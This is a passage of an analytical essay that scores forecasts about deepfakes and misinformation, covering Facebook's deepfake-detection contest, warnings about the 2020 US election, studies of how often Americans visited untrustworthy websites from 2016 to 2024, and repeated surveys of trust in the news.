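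Gartner's prediction about laws came true. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*, a review of 2019, reports that China restricted falsified media that year and that California passed a similar law. China is a major country by any definition, so its restrictions alone fulfil the forecast. The United States is a less clear case, because its first federal law on deepfakes, which President Trump signed in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act, did not restrict what anyone could post. It required a report on foreign uses of deepfakes as weapons, obliged the government to tell Congress about foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at US elections, and set up a prize for research on detection. The forecast was easy to fulfil, because only one major country had to pass a law that sought to curb false information, whether or not the law worked.

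### Facebook's detection contest

The best evidence on the prediction about detection comes from a contest that Facebook ran with Microsoft, Amazon and several universities, announced in September 2019 with $1 million in prizes. As Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explain in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Facebook paid actors to let researchers swap their faces, and gave contestants about 119,000 ten-second clips, 100,000 of them fake, to train their software on. Teams could compare their results during the contest on a public test of 4,000 new clips. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that no contestant had seen. Half were fake, and half came from the internet, where Facebook had no control over how people had made them.

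The contest drew 2,114 teams. Kahn (2020) reported in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes* that several programs were more than 82% accurate on the public test, but that the best was only 65% accurate on the hidden clips. Guessing would have been right half the time.

The detailed scores look worse. Contestants had to give a probability that each clip was fake, and the organisers ranked them by log loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the program gave to the right answer. Like the Brier score, log loss rewards honest probabilities, but it punishes confident mistakes more heavily. A perfect program scores 0, and one that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. About 40% of the entries did worse than that. The winner, a Belarusian engineer named Selim Seferbekov, scored 0.20 on the clips Facebook had made and 0.66 on those from the internet, barely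 better than answering 50% every time. The third-placed team scored 0.70 on the internet clips, slightly worse than that baseline.

Dolhansky and colleagues were more positive about the best programs' ability to rank clips. Given one fake and one genuine clip from the internet, these programs would rate the fake as more suspicious about 73% of the time, even though their probabilities were unreliable. But ranking is less useful on a real platform, where fakes may be fewer than one in a million videos. At that rate, a detector that caught every fake and wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine videos would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each fake it found. Dolhansky and colleagues called detection "still an unsolved problem".

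Fakes were therefore ahead of detectors in 2020, as Gartner had predicted. But Daryl Plummer, a Gartner analyst, said in the same press release that detection already lagged behind creation in 2017. The forecast was that the existing situation would continue, so a no-change baseline would have been just as accurate. The contest also provides no evidence on the second half of the forecast, that the gap would make people distrustful. Two of the three main predictions came true, but they were easy to meet. The third, which would have been remarkable, failed on any useful definition.

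### A bet on the 2018 midterms

Deepfakes are named after an anonymous user who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces in December 2017. Within months, researchers were betting on when a fake would cause a political scandal. *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) describes a bet on whether, by the end of 2018, anyone would make a deepfake of a political candidate that received more than two million views before someone debunked it. The prize was Manhattans for those who said yes and tiki drinks for those who said no. The best-known pair to bet were Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, and Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT. Hwang thought the commercial interest in such videos was obvious and wondered, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

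No such video is known to have appeared, so the "no" side won. As late as November 2019, Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox said his company had not seen a single malicious deepfake in circulation that tried to hide what it was (Meneses, 2021, *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*).

The bet was small, but it is one of the few forecasts from this period that anyone could settle without arguing about wording, because it specified a date, a threshold and a definition of the event. Anyone who bets at equal stakes must also think their side has at least an even chance of winning, which a vote in a canvassing does not show. But the stakes were drinks among colleagues, so people may have chosen sides partly for fun.

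The criterion excluded a well-known 2018 video in which the comedian Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump, because Obama was not a candidate and Peele had made the video as a warning about deepfakes. It would also have excluded a fake that a fact-checker exposed after 500,000 views, even if the fake then reached ten million people who never read the correction. The bet covered only how many people saw a fake, not whether it changed their beliefs or votes.

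### Warnings about the 2020 election

The next test was the 2020 presidential election. Meneses lists 11 warnings from politicians, researchers and security specialists. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, said that threatening the United States once required aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but that a realistic fake video could now undermine an election. Ben Sasse, another Republican senator, said deepfakes could destroy lives, upset financial markets and set off wars. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron wrote in 2019 that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Nina Schick, whose book on deepfakes came out in 2020, expected the corrupt information ecosystem to play an even greater role that year than in 2016.

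Most of these warnings cannot be scored, because nine of the 11 concern what deepfakes could do, or what would follow if someone used them well. Chesney and Citron made a stronger claim but gave no date. Only Schick said what would happen in 2020, and her claim was about false information in general. It has some support, since false claims of a stolen election helped bring a violent crowd to the Capitol in January 2021, but those claims did not depend on deepfakes. In December 2020 Schick published an article, "Don't underestimate the cheapfake", about media manipulated without AI. Paul Barrett of New York University came closest to a forecast about deepfakes themselves when he put them first in a list of disinformation predictions for 2020.

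A minority disagreed in advance. In a 2019 report on the illicit market for synthetic media, the security company Nisos said it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns in the near term, including the 2020 election. "Widespread" is vague, but the forecast had a time frame and could have proved wrong. According to CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think*, experts also doubted that a fake of a candidate would disrupt the vote. They worried more that the mere existence of deepfakes would cause confusion.

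*Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a forecast for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, gave the fullest reasons for doubt. A good deepfake needed a large collection of footage of its target, technical staff, and up to eight processors costing several thousand dollars each. It also needed a person to write a believable script, because the software had no understanding of what a politician might plausibly say. Cheaper methods already worked. People had slowed down videos of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk, and had passed off a 1978 photograph as one of Ilhan Omar, a congresswoman born in 1982. Hwang concluded that disinformation campaigns did not yet gain enough from deepfakes to justify the cost.

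He expected deepfakes to become cheaper to make and more numerous. But he thought popular tools would leave many examples online for researchers to train detectors on, making mass-produced fakes easier to catch. He saw a greater danger in a few custom-made fakes that a well-funded campaign saved for a crucial moment. In the long run he expected a stalemate between creation and detection, whereas Gartner had expected creation to win. The contest results, released a month later, fit his caveat that detectors often fail on unfamiliar fakes, but give less support to his hope that plentiful examples would solve the problem.

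Hwang's forecast was right about the near future, but most of its other predictions have no date. His position was also less comforting than "dissent" implies. In 2020 he and a co-author published an article titled "Deepfakes are coming for American Democracy", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021) cited as an example of alarm.

### What happened in 2020

The predicted deepfake scandal did not happen. Two days before the election, the technology writer Gary Grossman described the role of such videos as "little more than a cameo", in an article that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology quotes on its website. The manipulated videos that attracted attention were crude. In one, which the president tweeted, Joe Biden appeared to stick his tongue out. Another supposedly showed Biden wearing a hidden wire at a debate, but the wire was a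 crease in his shirt. AI did play a supporting part in one smear, a 64-page dossier on the Chinese business connections of Biden's son Hunter. Its named author, "Martin Aspen", did not exist, and his photograph was AI-generated.

The warnings about elections drew attention to a harm that had not happened, while deepfakes were already harming women. In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace Labs found that 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography, mostly using the faces of female celebrities. That year fraudsters also used fake audio of a chief executive's voice to steal hundreds of thousands of dollars from a British energy company.

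### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Meneses accepts that the warnings look exaggerated but argues that they worked because they were exaggerated. He says fear of a repeat of 2016 led people to act in time. Facebook announced rules against deceptive synthetic media in January 2020, and Twitter did so in February. California banned the malicious distribution of materially deceptive audio or video of candidates in the 60 days before an election, and Texas passed a law too. He says the public also became more alert, and he cites the cost and difficulty of making deepfakes as a further factor. Barrett, whose prediction had failed, also thought the warnings might have worked by convincing would-be forgers that someone would quickly expose them.

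The rival explanation is that deepfakes were unnecessary. NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?*, published a month before the vote, reported that selective editing and outright lies "have worked just fine". Hany Farid, an image forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the deepfake to a bazooka and simple video editing to a slingshot. Meneses's fourth factor, cost and difficulty, is largely the same explanation, and he concedes that it did not result entirely from efforts to stop deepfakes.

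Either explanation can account for the absence of deepfakes in 2020. But deepfakes were also missing from the 2018 midterms, before Facebook, Twitter or California had adopted their rules. The availability of easier ways to deceive people can explain that earlier absence, while the rules cannot.

The measures were also weak. The best detector in Facebook's contest misclassified about a third of the hidden clips, and Kahn reported that Facebook did not plan to use it in the same form. Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, argued that an imperfect system could still deter unskilled forgers. But foreign agents had little reason to fear a California law, and the 2019 federal law imposed no penalties.

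Meneses's best defence is his view that the platforms' software very likely stopped several deepfakes before anyone saw them. If so, the platforms had reason to mention it, but Twitter did not mention deepfakes when it summarised its election work and reported 300,000 labels on misleading tweets. In June 2020 Schroepfer said of deepfakes on Facebook's services, "It is not currently a big issue".

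Deepfakes have become common in later election campaigns as the tools have become cheaper, despite continued warnings and laws. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes one of a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, which a national Republican committee published with a tiny label during the 2026 midterm campaign. Cruder fakes were still the more widespread threat in the Philippine midterm elections, according to Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*.

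Easier methods of deception therefore explain most of what happened. The warnings may still have had some effect by making deepfakes riskier than ordinary editing, which filters did not detect. If so, they mainly led forgers to switch methods, and voters still saw false videos. Meneses, who finished his paper within three months of the election, agreed with Grossman that the reason for the shortage of malicious deepfakes was a matter of conjecture.

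### Why a self-defeating warning is hard to score

A warning is self-defeating if people act on it and so prevent what it describes. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about platforms, lawmakers and voters can change what it predicts. If the harm does not come, the person who gave the warning can say that it worked, so the warning can be shown to be wrong only if someone can rule out that explanation.

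Such a warning is hard to score because it is usually a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, with that condition left unstated. Once people do act, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance of a deepfake scandal if the platforms do nothing and a 10% chance if they respond, and that there is an 80% chance that they will respond. The overall chance is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If no scandal occurs, a published forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.08, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.72. Someone who publishes only the 60% has given a warning, but cannot fairly complain if others score it as a forecast. An expert who publishes all three numbers gives the public the warning and can also be scored.

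Few of the people who warned about 2020 gave even one number, so the only way to test the claim that their warnings prevented the harm is to look for signs that the warnings had an effect. Researchers can check whether the harm was already absent before anyone acted, whether it appeared in places that took no precautions, and whether the precautions were strong enough to work. Evidence that people planned a deepfake and gave up would be better, but nobody has produced any for 2020. These checks are not conclusive, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a warning succeeded. Without evidence that the warning worked, a prediction that something would happen by 2020 should count as failed if it did not happen.

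A false alarm can still be worth raising. Schroepfer said he wanted to prepare in advance and "not get caught flat-footed", which is reasonable if preparing takes few resources and the possible harm is large. That justifies the precaution, but it doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

Warnings can also be self-fulfilling, because telling people that they can no longer trust what they see may give them another reason for doubt. Chesney and Citron described a "liar's dividend", in which anyone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after President Ali Bongo, who had not appeared in public for months, released a video that the soldiers believed was fake. According to Meneses, Bongo later confirmed that it was real. If distrust rises, as Gartner predicted, the forecasts themselves may be part of the cause.

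## Records of what people saw online

Many forecasts about misinformation assume that people will see a lot of it. Since 2016, researchers have measured how much people see by using records of web browsing, television viewing and social media feeds instead of people's memories. Unreliable websites made up a small part of most Americans' news, and visits to them became less common between 2016 and 2024. But these records cover some kinds of misinformation far better than others, and a study of vaccine stories suggests that the kinds they leave out did more harm.

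### How an exposure study works

In a typical study, a survey company pays volunteers to install software that logs the web pages they open. Researchers then check the addresses against a list of unreliable websites. They rarely check whether individual articles are accurate, because one study can include millions of visits. A visit to a listed site counts as exposure to misinformation even if the article was accurate, and a false article on any other site does not count.

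The results therefore depend heavily on the list. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, compiled one that later researchers reused. The sites they labelled "black" came from existing lists, by journalists, fact-checkers and academics, of publishers of almost entirely fabricated stories. They found other candidates among sites that the fact-checking service Snopes had identified as sources of questionable claims. Annotators labelled a site "red" (Infowars, for example) if its falsehoods clearly reflected a flawed editorial process, and "orange" if they were less certain.

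*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) used 490 of these sites, 382 of them black. As a test of the list, the study looked at articles from the listed sites that professional fact-checkers had examined, and over 93% were false. Fact-checkers choose articles that look suspicious, so this figure does not apply to everything on the sites.

Many researchers now use ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites from 0 to 100 and treats those below 60 as untrustworthy, but the ratings don't cover every site. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* examined politicians' tweets from 2016 to early 2022. NewsGuard had rated the sites behind 46.5% of the links posted by members of the US Congress and 39.2% of those posted by British members of parliament, excluding links to social media and search engines.

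Lists of websites also go out of date, because many fake news sites disappear within months. And they don't cover a politician's false statement in a reputable newspaper, or a genuine photograph with a false caption.

### The 2016 election

Guess and colleagues analysed the browsing of 2,525 American adults on desktop and laptop computers from 7 October to 14 November 2016. They estimated that 44.3% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site during that period. On average, articles on such sites made up 5.9% of the news articles people read.

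An earlier analysis of the same election used a shorter list and found that 27% of people visited such a site and that the sites received 2.6% of visits to news. The longer list raised both figures considerably, although people's behaviour was the same.

Exposure also varied widely between groups. The 20% of Americans with the most conservative news diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites. In the most conservative tenth, 84% read at least one article from an untrustworthy conservative site, and the average was 91 articles. Among Donald Trump's supporters, 57% read at least one, compared with 28% of Hillary Clinton's. Facebook was an important route to untrustworthy sites. It was among the last few pages people had opened before 15.1% of visits to them, compared with 5.9% of visits to ordinary news sites. Of 111 people who read an article that fact-checkers had rejected, only three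 also read the fact-check.

Grinberg and colleagues studied 16,442 Twitter accounts that they had matched to voter registration records, which helped to exclude fully automated accounts. They estimated what appeared in each person's feed from the tweets of the accounts that person followed. From August to early December 2016, fake news sites accounted for 5.0% of political links in these feeds. Just 1% of the accounts received 80% of the links to these sites, and 0.1% posted nearly 80% of those that the group shared.

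Among accounts outside the 1% with extreme activity, fake news sites supplied an average of 1.18% of the political links in a person's feed. This is lower than the 5.0% because it weights each person equally, whereas the 5.0% is a share of all links, so accounts with enormous feeds dominate it.

The average Twitter feed contained 204 links to fake news sites in the last month of the campaign, but Grinberg and colleagues assumed that people see about 5% of their feeds, which would make about ten links. Among the heaviest consumers, the typical account received almost 4,700 political links a day, or one every 12 seconds of a 16-hour day, and the researchers thought that many of these accounts were partly automated. The 80% figure therefore probably overstates how far a few human readers dominated exposure.

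### False news as a share of all media use

Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, put fake news in the context of people's other media use, including television, games and music. They combined the television ratings company Nielsen's panel of about 100,000 viewers with panels that tracked computer and phone use. Their data cover January 2016 to December 2018.

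Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on media, and news of every kind took up at most 14.2% of that time. They spent 54 minutes a day on television news and less than ten on online news. Fake news accounted for 0.15% of media time, or about 40 seconds a day. This figure, mentioned earlier, covers more than fabricated stories because the 98 sites counted as fake news included hyperpartisan ones such as Breitbart.

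The 0.15% is consistent with the 5.9% that Guess and colleagues found. Forty seconds is about 7% of the time Americans spent on online news, which is close to 5.9% even though the two teams used different lists and units. The 44.3% is the share of people who visited such a site at least once. A forecaster who predicted that false news would be "widespread" could therefore cite the 44.3%, and a critic could cite the 0.15%.

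Allen and colleagues also found that 2% of panellists spent more time on fake news than on mainstream news, or 0.7% counting only those who spent at least a minute a day on fake news. Gartner had expected a majority by 2022, though this count covers only news sites. It leaves out television, for which Allen and colleagues had no equivalent list of fake news sources. They noted that regular news programmes can mislead through selective attention and spin, and suggested that ordinary news, or avoiding news, was a likelier source of public ignorance and polarization than fake news.

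### Visits from 2016 to 2024

Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, repeated the analysis by Guess and colleagues four years later, with the same survey company and the same number of weeks around the election. The share of adults who visited at least one listed site fell from 44.3% in 2016 to 26.2% in 2020. They had reasons to expect an increase, since the pandemic and claims of election fraud had produced a great deal of false content. Their list of sites was also more than three times as long, which should have led them to count more visits.

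The decline continued in 2024. *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* covers 1,069 adults and six million visits. Ross Dahlke presented figures from this work at a conference in June 2026. According to Bruns's record of the talk, *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2020 and 2024 US Elections* (2026), the share of American adults who visited untrustworthy websites was about 44% in 2016, 26% in 2020 and 16% in 2024.

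| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the sample | 2,525 | 1,151 | 1,069 |
| Share who visited an untrustworthy site | 44.3% | 26.2% | about 16% |
| Average visits by those who did | 32.1 | 22.8 | more than in 2020 |
| Share of visits that followed one to Facebook | 15.1% | 5.6% | about 3% |

The decline between 2016 and 2020 was probably smaller than the table suggests. The 2016 analysis covered only computers, while the 2020 analysis included phones, on which people mostly use apps that the software could not track. In 2020, 34.2% of computer users visited a listed site on their computers, while 13% of phone and tablet users did so on those devices. The fairest comparison is among computer users only, whose share fell from 44.3% to 34.2%, a drop of 10 points instead of 18.

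Moore and colleagues found that visits to ordinary news sites held steady, so a loss of interest in news does not explain the decline. Fact-checking does not explain it either, because the share of people who visited a fact-checking site fell from 25.3% to 13.1%. The decline was largest among people with liberal news diets and was not statistically significant among the most conservative tenth.

It is unclear from the visit logs whether people saw less false content or saw it where the logs did not record it. Facebook had started to label false posts, which may have reduced their reach. But people may also have become less willing to leave Facebook, and the logs don't record false headlines that people read in the feed without clicking. Visits to ordinary news sites held steady, which is weak evidence against this second explanation because those sites had never relied on Facebook as much.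 False content may also have moved to apps such as WhatsApp and TikTok.

S&P Global (2024) reported that NewsGuard had found 1,075 unreliable news sites made with AI by October 2024, more than twice as many as a year before. More people visited such sites in 2024 than in 2020, but these visits were a small fraction of all visits to untrustworthy sites, so the number of new sites was a very poor guide to exposure.

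The public made a similar mistake. In an April 2025 poll, 1,000 Americans were told that 26.2% of adults had visited an untrustworthy site around the 2020 election and asked whether the share in 2024 was higher. According to Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* (2025), 56% thought it was higher, 36% thought it was the same, and 8% correctly thought it was lower.

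These records begin in 2016, so they can be used to check forecasts for 2020 or later. They can't be used to find out whether people saw more false content in 2014 than in 2004, a comparison that would help in judging the earliest canvassings.

### Like-minded news

Some of the same records help test a prediction that Pew and Elon asked experts about in 2004, that most people would filter out information that challenged their views. Grinberg and colleagues found that a group of mainstream outlets supplied between 72% and 86% of the political links in people's Twitter feeds in 2016, depending on the user's politics. People on the extreme right had the lowest share, and they also received many links from a separate cluster of conservative sites, over two-thirds of which were fake news sites. Guess and colleagues concluded that echo chambers were deep but narrow, since the heavy readers of untrustworthy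 sites were only about a fifth of the public.

Facebook's own data are less reassuring. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation In Exposure To Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) examined the 2020 election using aggregated data on 208 million American users. Meta, Facebook's owner, provided the data as part of a joint project with academics. The study compared the political news people could have seen, because friends, pages or groups had posted it, with the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they clicked on, liked or shared. It then measured ideological segregation, meaning how far liberals and conservatives saw different material.

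Political segregation was high in the news that people could have seen, higher in what they saw, and highest in what they engaged with. Conservatives were almost the only audience for a substantial part of the news supply, with no equivalent among liberals. That part contained most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated false.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Solomon Messing disputes that the increase between what people could have seen and what they saw is evidence of a filter bubble. Messing, who co-wrote a 2015 study of the same subject with Facebook data, points out that in one of the 2020 platform experiments, Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed did. Both results can be true, because the first compares the ranked feed with everything available and the second compares it with a chronological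 feed. The second comparison is more useful for judging a forecast that algorithms would narrow people's views, because a platform has to put posts in some order.

Messing also argues that studies of whole websites understate how divided audiences are. A newspaper's audience looks mixed even if its liberal and conservative readers choose different articles. The website evidence against echo chambers is therefore weaker than it seems. The 2004 prediction is still not fully supported, because it was about most people and about a loss of consensus, which records of clicks cannot measure.

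### Low on average, high at the fringe

Budak and colleagues drew on much of this evidence to argue that public debate exaggerates how much false and extreme content people see. They say commentators often cite large totals without giving them as a share of everything people see. Facebook estimated that posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but these posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Even the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023, which had 776 million views in total, made up only 0.04% of all views. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

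Their other main point is that a small minority of users accounts for most exposure. They cite research in which 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 80% of the exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. In another study, fewer than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content from 2016 to 2019. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts in 2016. These users were mostly strong Republicans, and the study found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in their attitudes or votes.

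Budak and colleagues also warned against using shares and likes as evidence of what people see, because people choose what to post with an audience in mind. In one American study, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had publicly shared on Facebook at least 100 times, but only 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Their review mistakenly gives 6.7% as the share of political links seen on Twitter in 2016 that came from untrustworthy sources. In the study by Grinberg and colleagues, that was the share among links people posted, while the share among links in their feeds was 5.0%.

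Budak and colleagues concluded that platforms should be held accountable for what they show to people at the extremes, where harm is most likely. The strength of their argument depends on the harm in question. Low average exposure is good evidence against the idea that misinformation changes the minds of the public at large, but a small group may be enough to cause political violence. In *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, Dahlke and Hancock (2025) found that people who visited untrustworthy sites around the 2020 election were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won, though people who already doubted the result may have sought out such sites.

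A small group can also reach many others. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) summarised a study of a panel of more than 660,000 American voters on Twitter. During the 2020 election, 2,107 of them posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. About 5% of the registered voters on the platform followed at least one of those 2,107 people.

Browsing records provide little evidence about whether exposure decided elections. Guess and colleagues looked for a link between visits to untrustworthy conservative sites and support for Trump, but their sample could rule out only effects of ten percentage points or more. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each.

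### Misleading stories that were not false

A more serious objection is that researchers counted the wrong content. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested the common belief that false posts had discouraged Americans from getting COVID-19 vaccines. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how vaccine headlines changed people's stated willingness to be vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

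Each view of a link that fact-checkers had flagged as false put people off vaccination more than a view of an unflagged link. But flagged links received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, or 0.3%. Unflagged stories that raised doubts about the vaccines, many of them from mainstream news outlets, received far more. The *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor's death, mentioned earlier, had more than 50 million views, about six times as many as all the flagged links together. Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged sceptical content lowered willingness to be vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, about 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged falsehoods.

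The vaccine study only partly rebuts Budak and colleagues. It confirms that few people saw flagged falsehoods, but undermines the inference that misleading content as a whole was rare or harmless. Duncan Watts co-wrote both papers, as well as the 2020 study of television and web use.

The estimate relies on what people in an experiment said they would do after reading a headline, and some who said they would refuse a vaccine may later have had one. Facebook reduced the circulation of posts that fact-checkers rated false, so fact-checking may partly explain their small audience. The wider category is also hard to define. Allen, Watts and Rand measured whether a story made people less willing to be vaccinated, not whether it misled them. An accurate and fair report of a rare side effect could also make people less willing, and few would call it misinformation.

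The prediction that people would see a flood of invented stories was wrong for most Americans, but over the same years there is better support for the prediction that the information people saw would mislead them, at least on vaccines. No one has produced a comparable estimate for politics.

### What the records leave out

The best evidence concerns American adults using web browsers. Private messages are almost entirely missing, because logging software does not record what people read in WhatsApp or by text. Most video is missing too. Allen and colleagues used YouTube's own categories to estimate how much of the time spent on the site went to news and politics, but they could not estimate how much of that was false. Researchers who count links also miss memes and screenshots. If the left spreads more of its misinformation in these forms than the right does, as Moore and colleagues think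 possible, browsing records exaggerate the difference between the parties.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. Budak and colleagues cite a study of the United States, Britain, France and Germany in which untrustworthy sites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic from 2017 to 2021. They stress that there is little research on countries outside the United States and Western Europe, some of which have fewer independent publishers and more censorship, and that platforms have invested less in moderating languages other than English. Harm may be greater in those countries, and low exposure in the United States is not evidence against that.

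Platforms hold the data that would fill many of these gaps, but they have become less willing to share them. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, which made it much more expensive to repeat a study like Grinberg and colleagues'. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Misinformed about misinformation*, a reply to the argument that researchers have overstated the problem, reports that the loss of cooperation is worst in the Global South.

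## Repeated surveys of trust, belief and polarization

To test a forecast that people would change how much they believed or trusted what they read, or how they felt about the other political side, one needs surveys that ask similar samples the same question in different years. Browsing records don't show these attitudes.

### Why one poll is not enough

Two polls of Americans in September 2026 gave results for trust in the news that were 29 points apart. Gallup found that 33% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, according to *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) reports that 62% had a lot of or some trust in information from national news organisations. Both can be right, because people who would not report a "fair amount" of trust may still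 report "some".

Mixing Gallup's and Pew's figures can produce opposite trends. In 2016, Gallup measured trust at 32% and Pew at 76%. Trust would appear to have nearly doubled between Gallup's 2016 figure and Pew's 2026 figure, but to have fallen by more than half between Pew's 2016 figure and Gallup's 2026 figure.

A single poll can also make an old belief look new, because a high figure can be mistaken for evidence of a surge in conspiracy theories. In March 2020, 50% of Americans agreed that the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was murdered to cover up the activities of his network. When Uscinski, Enders and colleagues repeated the question 14 months later for *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (2022), the figure was 48%.

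A repeated survey can also change its method. In Pew Research Center's series, trust in information from social media fell from 39% to 26% between July and November 2019, and trust in national news organisations fell from 75% to 65%. The real fall in trust in social media over those four months was probably smaller. Pew notes that its question wording has changed over time, which may explain part of the drop.

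### Trust in the news

Gallup has the longest series. It first asked in 1972 how much trust people have in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly (*Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*). According to *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025), between 68% and 72% expressed confidence in the 1970s. Trust was 53% at the next reading, in 1997, fell to 44% in 2004 and has not reached a majority since. It was 32% in 2016, 45% in 2018, 40% in 2020 and a record low of 28% in 2025, before recovering to 33% in 2026.

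In this series, trust in the news therefore fell most between the 1970s and 1997, by at least 15 points, before most Americans were online. The internet may have contributed to the later decline.

Politics also moves the figures quickly, producing swings too large for a slow effect of technology to explain. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the 2026 recovery mainly to Republicans, whose trust rose from 8% to 22% in a year. Democrats' trust barely changed, from 51% to 50%. It had peaked at 76% in 2018, during Donald Trump's first term, and Fischer writes that Trump's election in 2016 drove the gap between the parties to a historic high.

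Pew's series is shorter but separates types of source. The table gives the percentage of American adults with at least some trust in information from each type, with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

| Survey | National news: all | Democrats | Republicans | Social media: all | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2016 | 76 | 83 | 70 | 34 | 36 | 32 |
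| Mar 2017 | 72 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 37 | 33 |
| Mar 2018 | 71 | 83 | 57 | 33 | 36 | 29 |
| Jul 2019 | 75 | 86 | 64 | 39 | 43 | 35 |
| Nov 2019 | 65 | 81 | 49 | 26 | 30 | 22 |
| Jun 2021 | 58 | 78 | 35 | 27 | 34 | 19 |
| Aug 2022 | 61 | 77 | 42 | 33 | 38 | 27 |
| Sep 2024 | 59 | 78 | 40 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| Mar 2025 | 67 | 81 | 53 | 41 | 38 | 45 |
| Sep 2025 | 56 | 69 | 44 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Sep 2026 | 62 | 73 | 50 | 38 | 40 | 37 |

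Trust in national news organisations fell by 14 points over the decade, with a drop of 20 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats. Trust in local news organisations fell less, from 82% to 75%.

Gallup's figures for the same decade show no decline, with 32% in September 2016 and 33% in September 2026. Much of the difference from Pew comes from the starting month. Gallup's figure was 40% in September 2015 and fell during the 2016 presidential campaign. Pew's first survey was in February 2016, before most of that campaign, and by its second survey Republicans' trust had fallen by 14 points. The Pew–Elon canvassing on trust took place between the two starting points, in the summer of 2016. A scorer could therefore report a clear fall using Pew's series or no change using Gallup's.

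Older Americans now trust the media more than younger ones do. In the early 2000s, about half of Americans in every age group trusted the media by Gallup's measure. In Gallup's combined data for 2023 to 2025, 43% of those aged 65 and over did so, compared with no more than 28% of any younger group. The gap is smaller in Pew's 2026 figures, in which 60% of people under 30 had at least some trust in national news organisations, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over.

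The United States is an unusual case, so it helps to look at other countries. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asks people in an annual online survey, the *Digital News Report*, whether they trust most news most of the time. The average across countries was 44% in 2021, during the pandemic, and 40% in each year from 2023 to 2025. Vera Files' *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall* (2026) reports that the latest average, from more than 97,000 adults in 48 markets, is 37%, the lowest since the institute began tracking trust in 2015. The first surveys covered only about a dozen countries, and the average has changed partly because others joined, so it is safer to compare each country with its own past.

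The choice of year also matters. In the Philippines, 27% trusted most news in 2020, 38% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Someone who scored a forecast in 2025 would have found an 11-point rise since 2020, while someone who scored it in 2026 would have found a one-point rise. Ireland, Thailand, Peru and Poland were also among the markets with the steepest falls in 2026.

### Trust in social media and in online dealings

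In 2016, Pew and Elon asked about trust in the internet itself, which these questions about the news don't measure. The closest repeated measure is Pew's question about trust in information from social media sites. The share of Americans with at least some trust in that information was 34% in February 2016 and 38% in September 2026, with a low of 26% and a high of 41% in between.

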